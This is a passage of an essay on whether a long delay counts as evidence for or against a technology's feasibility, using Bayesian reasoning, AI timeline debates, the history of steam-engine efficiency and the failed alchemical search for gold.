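# Does slow development show that a transformative technology is making real progress?

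## The argument from slow development and what it can prove

A transformative technology changes production or daily life across much of an economy, as steam power and electricity did. Many such technologies matured slowly, meaning that decades or more passed between the first serious attempts and practical success. People who defend a technology that is late in arriving often cite this history. They argue that steam power took generations, so a few decades without success prove little. Their critics cite the alchemists, who tried for centuries to turn base metals into gold and never succeeded.

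Both comparisons turn up in disputes about artificial intelligence, once in the same exchange. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a machine-learning conference that the field had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, called the analogy "insulting" and "wrong", as Synced (2017) reported. His written reply used the other comparison, pointing out that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. But they were arguing about whether engineers may rely on methods that nobody can yet explain. Three recent writers come closer to the separate question of how much a long delay should count for or against a technology.

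### Who argues from slowness, and about what

Amar Bhidé's *Note on Productive Knowledge* (2021) treats transformative products as the result of a long accumulation of ideas. Its main example is fixed-wing flight. George Cayley stated the principle in 1809, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. In hindsight, the principle was sound, and the failures in between came from poor wings, propellers and controls. Nobody could be sure of that at the time, and Bhidé grants that the effort, "like alchemy, could have been a fantasy". Chemists screened more than 600 compounds over more than ten years before they had ibuprofen, and their search could have been as futile as the attempts to cure the common cold. But failure was no more certain than success, and the makers of buggy whips and oil lamps who bet against new products lost badly. In Bhidé's view, people who persist and people who give up are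 both making a leap of faith.

The other two writers discuss the pace of AI. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks attacks predictions that language models and humanoid robots will remake the economy within a few years. Jason Crawford, writing for Roots of Progress (2024), uses the steam engine to make a case more favorable to AI. Crawford expects AI to bring a great deal of growth but guesses that the transition "will take decades", because earlier ones did. In a reply to a reader, Crawford likened present AI to early steam engines, which pumped water well but were bad at turning wheels.

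One can draw a weak claim from this material, that slowness does not show failure, or a strong one, that slowness is itself a sign of real progress. Bhidé defends the weak claim. Brooks and Crawford forecast how fast a technology will spread, which commits them to neither claim. None of the three argues for the strong claim, and people seldom state it outright. Listeners assume it when they take "steam took a century as well" as a reason for confidence. They have turned "great technologies are slow" into "slow technologies are great", which does not follow, since alchemy was also slow and it failed.

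### Brooks's four time scales

One problem is that "slow" can describe several different processes. Brooks distinguishes four and complains that people "jump between them". The last column of the table adds what a delay in each process would be evidence about.

| Time scale | Brooks's estimate of its length | Brooks's examples | What a delay bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research ideas | 10 to 20 years to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes far longer | Neural networks: about 60 years | Whether anyone can make the thing work |
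| Hype | No general figure; "AI agents" went from obscurity to bus advertisements in about a year | Blockchain, the metaverse, expert systems | What the press and investors are watching |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix and Linux; self-driving cars | How quickly users and suppliers take up something that works |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Household electricity, air transport, shipping containers | How much else has to change around it |

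The usual comparison with steam confuses deployment with research. The Economist's *The AI boom* points out that James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam overtook water as a source of industrial power only in the 1830s in Britain and the 1860s in America. Engines were in commercial use throughout those sixty to a hundred years. The delay was in diffusion, the spread of a working technology among its users. Diffusion is the third time scale, so the steam figure can't justify a delay in the first, when a machine has yet to work at all.

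People also make the opposite inference, from fast research to fast deployment, and this is the one that annoys Brooks. Once a laboratory method is solid, researchers release major refinements about every six months, and onlookers assume that deployment will be as fast. But deployment can be slower, as it was with Linux. Computer science students all knew of it within five years of its start in 1991, yet Microsoft adopted it only in 2012, although copying software costs almost nothing.

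One weakness of the scheme is that some delays belong to two time scales at once. Brooks classes self-driving cars as deployment, counting from a 1987 talk that showed Ernst Dickmanns's car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. But that car was far from the solidly engineered product that deployment is supposed to start with, and by Brooks's own account the idea of a practical driverless car took hold only around 2007. Crawford's early steam engines are a similar case, because whether a technology works depends on the purpose. They worked only for pumping, and someone who had seen one pump out a mine still did not know whether an engine could pull a carriage.

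A reader objected to Brooks that the cycles are getting shorter, so what once took fifty years might now take ten. Brooks answered that everyone in the earlier examples had also thought their own time was different. That is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show whether the cycles have shortened. Crawford concedes that they have, since farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, but still expects AI to take decades. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar forecast by considering three stages: methods, applications and adoption. These arguments all concern how long a success will take to spread, and they don't explain how to recognise one while it is still developing.

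Slow development can also be an argument for funding research. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (2025), Brooks asks for steady public funding and cites a contribution he made forty years ago, which took thirty years to begin to be practical. This example supports the weak claim well enough, since a funder who had cancelled that line of work after twenty years would have made a mistake. But a funder can't tell from it which other twenty-year-old projects deserve the same patience.

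### What "not here yet" is worth as evidence

Probability theory settles the strong claim fairly quickly. Let F be the hypothesis that a project's goal is feasible, N the hypothesis that it is not, and E a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

P(F | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | F) / P(E | N)] × [P(F) / P(N)]

The bar means "given". The left side gives the odds that the goal is feasible after considering the evidence, and the last fraction gives the odds before. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio.

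Let E be the fact that nobody has reached the goal yet. If the goal is impossible, E is certain, so P(E | N) is 1. If the goal is feasible, P(E | F) is at most 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1, so the delay by itself can never count in favour of feasibility. The ratio equals 1 only when even a feasible project could not have been finished by now. In every other case, the delay counts against feasibility, a little or a lot.

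An example with invented numbers shows the sizes involved. An observer starts at even odds, a probability of 50%. Suppose that 70% of feasible projects of this kind are still unfinished after 40 years. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 1, the odds fall from 1 to 0.7, and the probability of feasibility falls to 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. Then the observer learns that the project has made progress in the right direction, and judges this three times likelier if the goal is feasible than if it is not. The odds rise to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and the probability to 2.1/3.1, or about 68%. The same progress without the forty-year delay would have brought it to 75%. (The factor of three has to hold among projects that are already forty years old and unfinished. Otherwise the observer counts some of the evidence twice.)

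The steam comparison can legitimately change the 70% figure. If history suggests that 95% of feasible projects of this kind are unfinished after forty years, the delay lowers the observer's probability only from 50% to about 49%, which gives a critic very little evidence. If only 10% are unfinished by then, the probability drops to about 9%. Showing that worthy technologies are usually slow to develop is therefore useful for weakening an objection, but it adds no evidence in the technology's favor.

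One reply is that there is more evidence than the technology's absence. After forty years, able people still work on it and investors still fund it, which perhaps happens more often when the goal is feasible. If so, the ratio for "still pursued after forty years" could exceed 1. But persistence would then be indirect evidence, and its value would depend on why people keep working. If results keep them working, it is better to examine the results. Hope and prestige would keep people working just as long on an impossible goal such as alchemy, which Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle both pursued (Quartz, *artificial intelligence programmers are trying to turn code into intelligence*).

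Another reply is that large technologies take longer to develop than small ones. If so, forty years without results favour a large technology still on its way over a small one that should have been finished by now. But they do not count against the hypothesis behind the alchemy comparison, that the technology is impossible.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of calculation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson put a starting weight of 20% on AGI being impossible and updated it on the 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020. The result depends heavily on how easy AGI had seemed at the outset. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the weight on "impossible" rises only to 23%. If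 it was 1 in 10, the weight rises to 67%, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 0.12 against feasibility. The lack of success is therefore much stronger evidence against AGI for someone who expected quick results than for someone who always expected it to take a long time. Davidson thought the higher starting chances implausible, and concluded that the failure so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. The forecast is now dated, and Davidson set the starting weights by intuition, but the calculation still illustrates how strong or weak the evidence from a delay can be.

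A delay can also lower the chance that a goal is possible while raising the chance that the next attempt will reach it. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67%, and after seven it falls to 33%. Over the same search, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17% and then to 33%. So a researcher who feels closer to success after every failure and an outsider who is losing faith in the project may both be right.

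The rising hope depends on knowing how many drawers there are, and researchers seldom know the equivalent number. In Davidson's basic model the search has no known end, and the chance of success in the next year falls with every failure. When Davidson assumes that AGI needs several separate achievements, the yearly chance starts very low, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) observes that in the standard economic model of a single uncertain project, a lack of success is evidence about whether the project is any good. In the paper's own model, the searcher grows more hopeful about the remaining projects and never willingly stops. None of these results breaks the limit of 1. They concern where or when to look next, assuming there is something to find.

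### Direction of progress

In the worked example, everything that favoured the project came from the factor of three, which was based on the direction of progress. Direction of progress means whether the improvements people are making reduce the obstacles between the present state and the stated goal. To judge it, an observer has to know the goal and have some idea of the obstacles.

Improvement alone is not enough to show real progress, because almost any long effort improves at something. Workers grow more skilled, equipment gets better and budgets rise whether or not the goal can be reached, so these gains are about equally likely under both hypotheses and their likelihood ratio is near 1. According to Quartz, the alchemists mistook the attributes of gold for its cause, when those attributes follow from what gold is made of. An alchemist who matched the colour of gold more closely each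 year would have improved by that measure without getting any nearer to making gold. The article makes the same criticism of AI, arguing that skills such as pattern-spotting and language are only signs of intelligence. This criticism at least has the right form, because it identifies a specific obstacle that the work is supposed to have left untouched. It can be answered with evidence about what AI systems come to do, but not with the number of years they have taken.

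The goal needs to be stated just as carefully, because a technology can progress until it works and still not transform anything. Bhidé tells the story of Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin, who first formulated the idea of a rigid airship in 1874 and patented the details in 1895. An airline was flying his ships commercially in 1910 and had carried more than 10,000 passengers by the start of the First World War. Regular transatlantic service followed in 1930. The airship therefore met the goal of carrying paying passengers across an ocean, but it failed to become the way people cross oceans, because the Hindenburg burned in 1937 and aeroplanes took over the work that airships had pioneered.

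Hindsight is another problem. Cayley's principle looks obviously right today because aircraft fly, and transmutation by furnace looks obviously hopeless because chemists have since learned what an element is. The people who had to decide whether to continue could not have known either fact. A fair test of the argument from slowness must therefore use only what an observer could have known before the outcome. That applies to steam power and alchemy, to powered flight and nuclear fusion, and to the two main traditions in AI: symbolic AI, whose programs reason by explicit rules that people write, and neural networks, whose many simple connected units learn the strengths of their connections from data.

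## Steam power

A steam engine was in commercial use as early as 1712. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger in Dartmouth, England, designed it to pump water out of mines. By the late 1830s, engineers in Cornwall were getting about eight times as much work from a pound of coal as engines around Newcastle had produced in 1769. The slow development that defenders of late technologies like to cite was therefore mostly the improvement and spread of a machine that people were already buying.

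### The first working engine

Newcomen's engine had an upright cylinder, open at the top, with a piston inside. A chain joined the piston to one end of a rocking beam, and the pump rod hung from the other. The weight of the rod pulled the piston up while steam from a boiler, at roughly atmospheric pressure, filled the cylinder below it. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, lifting the rod and the water.

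The cold jet chilled the cylinder ten or twelve times a minute, and much of the coal went on reheating it for the next stroke. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, points out that this was no serious drawback at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Local craftsmen could build most of the engine, and it was safe because it needed no high pressure. Owners had installed 97 engines by 1733, when the patent expired, and they added 442 over the next four decades. These counts include a few of Thomas Savery's simpler steam pumps. The cost of fuel limited the engine's use in the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, where coal came by sea.

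In 1728 Marten Triewald, who had built several steam engines in the north-east of England, put one up at the Dannemora mines in Sweden with an unusually large cylinder, 36 inches across. It ran but kept breaking down, and the mine dismantled it in 1734. The episode discouraged further attempts in Sweden. An observer there might have judged this type of engine a failure, though British mines had by then been using such engines for twenty years.

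The development of steam power looks slower the earlier the starting date. Around AD 100 Hero of Alexandria built a toy in which escaping steam spun a hollow ball. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, call it a steam engine, and someone who starts there can say that steam power took sixteen centuries to develop. Nuvolari leaves Hero in the "pre-history" and begins in the 1690s, as most historians do. The later date seems right, because Hero's ball had no piston and did not use a vacuum, and no continuous effort led from it to the mine pump.

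The real predecessor of Newcomen's engine was an apparatus that Denis Papin described in 1690, in which a piston moved as steam condensed beneath it. Papin, who had assisted Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle, drew on seventeenth-century experiments with air pressure. Newcomen's engine came only twenty-two years later, so steam barely counts as a case of slow development. The centuries after Hero are poor evidence of how long steam power takes to develop, because hardly anyone was trying to develop it.

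### Saving coal

For about fifty years after 1712 engineers mainly made the engine bigger and cheaper. Its power was the product of the average pressure on the piston, the length of the stroke, the area of the piston and the number of strokes a minute. The atmosphere fixed the pressure, and the number of strokes varied little. An owner who wanted twice the power therefore needed twice the piston area, which meant a cylinder about 40% wider. A table of recommended sizes from 1721 stopped at 40 inches, but by the 1770s builders were regularly making 72-inch cylinders. They also replaced brass with cast iron, which was cheaper. But an observer in the 1760s could fairly have said that nobody had dealt with the engine's main fault, which was that the jet sprayed cold water into a hot cylinder.

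People needed to compare an engine's work with the coal it burned to tell whether that fault was shrinking. The lasting measure was duty, the number of pounds of water an engine raised one foot per bushel of coal. James Watt introduced it in the 1770s, but the earliest figures in the series come from the engineer John Smeaton's 1769 survey of fifteen Newcastle engines. Although Smeaton used a slightly different measure, William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, from the 1840s, gives his results as duty. The average was 5.59 million, with 3.22 million for the worst engine and 7.44 million for the best, so engines of the same basic design differed by a factor of more than two.

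Masterton (2024) recounts in *Smeaton vs Watt* that Smeaton then built an experimental engine at home and ran 130 tests on it, varying one factor at a time, such as the load on the piston, the timing of the valves or the form of the water jet. In 1772 he applied the results to a new engine at Longbenton, near Newcastle, which reached 9.45 million, 69% above the average of the fifteen and 27% above the best of them. But it was still a Newcomen engine and wasted heat in the same way.

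Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, had found out why adjusting the engine could improve it only to a limited extent. Keeping the cylinder hot saved coal, but some of the injected water then boiled, because water boils at a lower temperature in a partial vacuum. The new steam weakened the vacuum and reduced the engine's power. Cooling the cylinder enough for a good vacuum wasted coal. In 1765 Watt thought of letting the steam condense in a separate vessel, the condenser, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to push the piston down.

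The first full-scale engines followed only in 1776, partly because Watt's design needed a much more accurate cylinder than Newcomen's. John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1774 could make one. Scherer, an economist whom Nuvolari quotes, thinks it goes too far to call the lack of such a cylinder the gating constraint, meaning the missing material, component or piece of knowledge without which a technology cannot work. A few Watt engines ran without Wilkinson's cylinders, and a leakier engine with a separate condenser would still have had some success.

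Smeaton doubted the reports of Watt's success and tested two of the new engines around 1778. One had a duty of about 18 million and the other about 18.5 million, and he concluded that Watt's engines did twice the duty of his own. Masterton puts the advantage at three times, which better fits a comparison with the older engines. Smeaton's tests are unusually good evidence because he was a competitor. In 1779 he still argued in an anonymous letter to a newspaper that Watt's royalty would cancel the saving, but he conceded a few years later.

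Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a share of the coal saved, so their royalty depended on measurement. According to Pole's treatise, a committee tested two old engines at Poldice, a Cornish mine, in 1778 and found a duty of 7.04 million, which became the standard for comparison. Against that standard, an engine with a duty of 19.57 million burned 64% less coal for the same pumping. Against Smeaton's best engine, the saving would have been 52%, and mine owners later complained that the standard left out Smeaton's improvements. They had agreed to it, however, and they are said to have paid nearly £180,000 for coal savings alone, according to Pole.

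Higher duty was worth paying for only where coal was expensive. According to calculations by the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann, which Nuvolari uses, a new Watt pumping engine made sense once coal cost more than 5 shillings 10 pence a ton. Replacing a working Newcomen engine made sense only above 11 shillings 3 pence. This helps explain why British owners installed 616 engines of the older types between 1775 and 1800, compared with 479 of Watt's.

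### A plateau, and then Cornwall

Duty in Cornwall then stopped rising. Pole gives an average of 19.57 million for seventeen Watt engines in 1793, though no authenticated report supports it. In 1798 a dispute about performance led a committee of five to run a new test of twenty-three engines. The average, excluding two doubtful results, was only 15.78 million. The best engine, at Herland, reached about 27 million. Watt went to see it, pronounced it perfect, and reportedly said that no further improvement was to be expected.

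The first full-year average from a new system of inspection, in 1812, was 19.3 million. Nearly two decades had passed with no measurable gain, and an observer who relied on either the trend or the inventor's opinion would have concluded that the engine was close to its limit. Watt's patent was part of the cause, since it ran until 1800 and was broad enough to cover rival designs. Watt also opposed high-pressure steam because he feared that boiler explosions would discredit all steam power. But the plateau lasted about ten years after the patent expired, so the patent can't fully explain it.

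The expansive use of high-pressure steam ended it. If the inlet valve closes early in the stroke, the trapped steam keeps pushing the piston as it expands. This extra work needs no extra coal, and it would be lost if the valve stayed open for the whole stroke. If pressure is inversely proportional to volume, steam cut off after a quarter of the stroke does 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4, times the work it would do without expansion. Real engines gained less, because steam cools as it expands and the piston has to work against some pressure on its other side.

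Watt had understood the principle of expansion, but engines working at nearly atmospheric pressure could gain little from it. He calculated that expansion would give 26 million, but according to Grace's Guide, Thomas Lean, who later inspected Cornish engines, could find no record that any engine of that period had achieved this. In 1812 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick combined Watt's condenser with high-pressure steam, commonly at about 40 pounds per square inch. Trevithick's boiler could withstand this pressure, and its fire burned in a tube running through the water, so less heat escaped.

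From 1811 a group of mine owners paid Joel Lean, and later Thomas Lean, to inspect their engines and publish the duty of each one every month. Thomas Lean said in evidence to Parliament, reprinted in Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine*, that nearly all the Cornish miners employed him for this. In the same evidence, three of the largest mines asked Parliament not to restrict high-pressure engines. The figures in this table from 1812 onwards come from the Leans.

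| Year | Engines | Average duty (millions) | Best engine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | 15 Newcomen engines, Newcastle | 5.59 | 7.44 |
| 1772 | Smeaton's engine, Longbenton | 9.45 | |
| 1778 | 2 old engines, Poldice | 7.04 | |
| 1793 | 17 Watt engines, Cornwall | 19.57 | |
| 1798 | 21 Watt engines, Cornwall | 15.78 | about 27 |
| 1812 | 21 engines, Cornwall | 19.3 | |
| 1820 | 46 engines, Cornwall | 28.7 | 41.3 |
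| 1828 | 57 engines, Cornwall | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| 1835 | 51 engines, Cornwall | 47.8 | 91.7 |
| 1838 | 61 engines, Cornwall | 48.7 | 84.2 |

The averages cover a changing group of engines, and better design does not explain all of the rise. The duty of a Boulton and Watt engine at Stray Park rose from 16 million to 32 million within three years of the first inspection, presumably because its operators took more care once everyone could see the results. But by 1873 the duty of Cornish engines had "greatly fallen off" over the previous thirty years, according to the Institute of Mechanical Engineers' *Proceedings*.

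Duty can be converted into thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's heat that an engine turns into useful work. The calculation needs a weight for the bushel, which was a measure of volume. A bushel of Newcastle coal weighed about 84 pounds, and a bushel of the Welsh coal that Cornwall used weighed about 94. It also needs a heat value, here 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) per pound of coal, with each Btu equal to 778 foot-pounds of work. For the Newcastle engines of 1769 and the Watt engines of 1793 the results are:

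5.59 million / (84 × 10,000 × 778) = 0.86%

19.57 million / (94 × 10,000 × 778) = 2.7%

On the same assumptions, the Cornish average for 1838 is 6.7%. The assumed heat value of 10,000 is roughly what Nuvolari's rule of thumb implies, but it is low for good steam coal. At 14,000, the first two results fall to 0.6% and 1.9%. The gain from the first to the second is 3.1 times with either heat value. The raw duty figures give a larger gain of 3.5 times because the Cornish bushel held more coal.

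### What rising duty did not predict

An engine with a high duty pumped water cheaply, but factories also needed smooth rotation, and Newcomen's engine moved too jerkily to provide it. Mill owners instead used the engine to pump water back up to a water wheel, which turned the machines. In the 1780s Watt achieved smooth rotation with gearing and a cylinder in which steam pushed the piston both ways. Of the 496 engines that Boulton and Watt had built by 1800, 62% produced rotation. Nobody could have predicted this development from the duty figures, but an observer who knew what mills needed could have watched engineers working on the problem.

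Duty would have been a misleading measure of progress towards locomotives. Around 1800 Trevithick built a small engine that used steam at about 25 pounds per square inch and then released it into the air. It had no condenser, air pump or beam, and it burned about 25% more coal than a Watt engine, so by duty it was a step backwards. But even Watt's engine was too heavy for a locomotive, as Jason Crawford notes in the Roots of Progress essay, and an engine small enough to move itself needed high-pressure steam. This is because, by the power formula, doubling the pressure doubles the power without a bigger cylinder.

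The duty series was therefore good evidence that steam was becoming a cheaper way to drain mines, since the measured savings would have been very unlikely otherwise. It was much weaker evidence that steam would one day pull trains, because the obstacle there was the engines' weight, and the series would have looked much the same if nobody had ever overcome it.

### Improvement before theory

The steam engine came before thermodynamics, as LeCun said in defence of deep learning, but not before all the relevant science. Papin had begun from the physics of the vacuum. For most of the period in the table, engineers thought of the engine as a kind of water wheel driven by the pressure of steam instead of the weight of water, and believed that heat passed through it without loss. George Lee, who owned a cotton mill in Salford, tried to check this by comparing the heat leaving the boiler with the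 heat reaching the condenser, and found them nearly equal. The engine was turning only 2% or 3% of the heat into work, too little for his methods to detect.

A wrong theory could do more harm than having no theory. Arthur Woolf, another Cornish engineer, believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to atmospheric pressure, and steam at 30 pounds to thirty times. He built an engine on this rule, with a high-pressure cylinder far too small. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* reports that when the engine failed, he spent time looking for a leak that did not exist. Trial and error eventually produced a Woolf engine that worked. In 1825 the mine at Wheal Alfred ran one against a Trevithick engine of similar size, and both gave about 42 million. The Cornish mines chose Trevithick's engine because it was cheaper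 to build and maintain.

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, had published the basic theory the year before, and almost nobody noticed. Carnot argued that the work available from an engine depends on the temperature difference between its hot and cold parts. In modern terms, no engine can convert more than (T₁ − T₀)/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₀ that of the condenser, both in degrees above absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 60/373, or 16%. Steam at 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure is at about 142°C, which raises the limit to about 25%. Nobody in 1798 could have known that the engine Watt called perfect was far below even the lower limit.

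Rudolf Clausius reconciled Carnot's argument with the conversion of heat into work in 1850, and William Rankine, a professor of engineering at Glasgow, explained the result to engineers. The theory soon proved useful to John Elder, a Glasgow shipbuilder who knew Rankine. Elder returned to two-cylinder engines and ran them at the higher pressures at which they save coal. His ship *Valparaiso* burned 25% less coal than a comparable ship with a one-cylinder engine. Around 1890 the best marine engines used a pound and a half of coal per horsepower-hour, less than a third of the usual figure a few decades earlier.

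The history of steam power supports the claim that engineers can make real progress without a theory when they can measure the results quickly. Smeaton, Watt and the Cornish engineers could tell within weeks whether a change had saved coal, but they had no idea how much more coal they could save.

### When steam changed the economy

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. The method counts the engines and railways that each worker had to work with, and the savings from cheaper steam power and transport. It leaves out indirect benefits, such as those that factories gain from being close together. The figures are percentage points a year:

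| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Almost all of the effect came after 1830, and until 1870 most of it came from railways, the use that duty did not predict. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the article version, puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. One reason for the delay is that Cornwall's savings did not spread elsewhere. Average duty there more than doubled between 1812 and 1830, but the annual cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill was £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830. A correspondent published Cornish duty figures in The Spectator in October 1829 (*Steam-Engines in Cornwall*), hoping people would ask why engines elsewhere did not match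 them. Coal was cheap in Lancashire, and according to Crafts, high pressure was not worthwhile in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s.

Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, argues that Crafts relied on bad data. Official returns for the county of Suffolk in 1870 recorded 1,792 horsepower of steam in use, but Bottomley's census of engines found at least 5,161. Bottomley extends the results to the whole country and estimates that manufacturers had at least twice as much steam power as historians had thought. Crafts's method also assumes that water or wind could have replaced steam at a price. In Bury St Edmunds, a Suffolk market town, engineers advised in 1858 that the river could not power a water supply at all, and the town installed a small steam engine.

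These are serious objections to the size of Crafts's estimates. They are weaker objections to the timing, because Bottomley could find only 16 engines in Suffolk as late as 1837, after which steam power there doubled every six or seven years. But Suffolk was a farming county with expensive coal, and industrial counties may have started earlier.

In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) uses Crafts's finding to argue that people should not expect new technologies such as AI to raise productivity immediately. This use is reasonable because Crafts measured how a working technology spread and produced economic gains, which corresponds to the last two of Brooks's four time scales.

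Even after two centuries, steam had not replaced every other source of power. Crawford points out that farmers still ploughed with horses, because steam engines never became light enough for widespread use on farms, where heavy machines damage the soil. Railways at first even increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. However, Bottomley's evidence shows that many British farmers did use steam. From the 1840s they used portable engines, which they could move to wherever they needed power, and by the 1860s one estimate held that any farm of 50 acres had enough work for one. Horses continued to pull ploughs until tractors with internal combustion engines replaced them in the early twentieth century.

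## Alchemy and the attempt to make gold

Alchemists tried to make gold for about fifteen centuries, from Roman Egypt in the first centuries AD to Paris in the 1770s, and nobody found a process that a second laboratory could repeat. Steam power, by comparison, took twenty-two years to go from Papin's apparatus to a commercial engine. Yet some of the best chemists in Europe tried to make gold, and what they knew about metals gave them reason to expect success.

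### Why gold-making seemed possible

Alchemists sought transmutation, which means turning one chemical element into another, usually a base metal such as lead into gold. In *Rêves d'or*, the historian and chemist Lawrence Principe (2017) describes their theory that metals were compounds of the same ingredients, not elements, and differed only in the purity and proportions of those ingredients. If that were true, a chemist who could adjust the proportions could turn lead into gold.

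Arabic writings under the name of Jabir ibn Hayyan, who died in the early ninth century, identified the ingredients as "mercury" and "sulphur". A review in Books & Culture of Principe's book *The Secrets of Alchemy* explains that these words stood for matter with certain qualities, such as heavy fluidity for mercury, and not for the modern elements. The review compares the philosopher's stone, the substance alchemists hoped would turn any metal into gold, to a catalyst, because it was meant to help the ingredients combine in the right way.

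Everyday observations fitted the theory. Many ores smell of sulphur when a smelter roasts them, and molten metals look like mercury. Refiners who heated lead often got a little silver out of it. An iron bar left in the water of certain mines seemed to turn into copper. Chemists now explain all this without transmutation. Many ores are compounds of sulphur, lead ore often contains silver, and the mine water holds dissolved copper, which settles on the bar as the iron dissolves. But in 1600 a reasonable person could have taken each observation as evidence for the theory.

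The new physics of the seventeenth century also made transmutation seem more plausible. Principe (2015) points out in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry* that if all substances consist of the same universal matter, anything can in principle become anything else. Robert Boyle, a leading advocate of this view, looked for the philosopher's stone for forty years and said he had seen lead become gold three times.

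### How to test for gold

Alchemists could make many things that looked like gold. A coppersmith who heated copper with zinc ore got brass, which is yellow all the way through. A gilder could dissolve gold in mercury, spread the paste on copper and drive off the mercury with heat. Someone who judged by colour would have seen a red or grey metal turn golden, and could have thought that a better recipe would produce real gold.

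But assayers, whose trade was to measure the gold or silver in a sample, did not rely on colour. Their main method was cupellation, which is older than alchemy. The assayer wrapped a weighed sample in lead and heated it in a cup of bone ash. Air turned the lead and any base metals into oxides, which melted and soaked into the cup, while silver and gold stayed behind as a bead. Nitric acid, available from about 1300, then dissolved the silver and left the gold. (The acid works properly only on a bead that is mostly silver, so the assayer often had to melt in extra silver first.)

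Suppose an alchemist melts 10 grams of gold with 5 grams of silver and 5 grams of copper, and presents the result as 20 grams of gold. Cupellation removes the copper and leaves a bead of 15 grams. Acid then removes the silver and leaves the 10 grams of gold the alchemist started with.

| Product | Why it looked like gold | What the assay left |
|---|---|---|
| Brass | Yellow all the way through | Nothing |
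| Gilded copper | A surface of real gold | The gold of the coating |
| Gold mixed with silver and copper | Much of the colour remained as the weight grew | The original gold |
| Residue of silver that already held some gold | It was gold | Real gold, from the starting material |

As the last row shows, an assay measures how much gold is in a sample but not where the gold came from. To rule out contamination, the alchemist also had to assay the starting materials.

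Anyone with a balance and a bowl of water could also tell gold from lead by density, since a cubic centimetre of gold weighs 19.3 grams and one of lead 11.3 grams. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* suggests that the similar densities of the two metals may have inspired the quest, though they are not very similar.

Alchemists therefore had a test at least as quick as the ones that guided Smeaton and Watt, but it helped them much less. A change to a steam engine might raise its duty by 5%, and the engineer would know to keep it. An honest assay of supposedly transmuted lead never showed any gold, so alchemists could not use it to tell which of two failed recipes was better. They looked for encouragement in other signs that counted as progress only if their theory was right, such as the sequence of black, white and red that, according to their books, the stone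 would pass through.

### Good experiments in a hopeless search

For a long time historians treated alchemy as superstition or fraud. In The New York Sun's *Alchemy Enters The Academy*, the historian William Newman complains that most people still group it with necromancy, witchcraft and astrology. Newman traces this mistake to nineteenth-century romantic ideas. Joly (2014), a French account of alchemy's history, argues that it was a rational study of matter with a coherent, teachable doctrine.

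Newman and Principe found the best evidence for this view in laboratory notebooks. George Starkey, an alchemist who moved from New England to London in 1650 and taught Boyle, wrote down what he expected from a process, tried it, and recorded where it had gone wrong. Starkey followed the Flemish chemist Jan Baptist van Helmont, who weighed materials before and after a reaction to account for everything that went in. Both men believed in transmutation, and van Helmont said he had turned mercury into gold with a powder from a stranger.

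Principe has also repeated alchemical procedures in a modern laboratory. Chemistry World's *A fresh look at alchemy* credits him with deciphering the alchemists' coded writings and finding sophisticated chemistry in them. For one experiment, he sealed gold in a flask with a specially prepared "philosophical mercury" and heated it for days. The mixture grew into the shape of a tree, as the old texts had described. An alchemist who saw this had a repeatable result that confirmed a prediction, but the amount of gold had not increased, and the result showed only that earlier writers had described a real reaction accurately.

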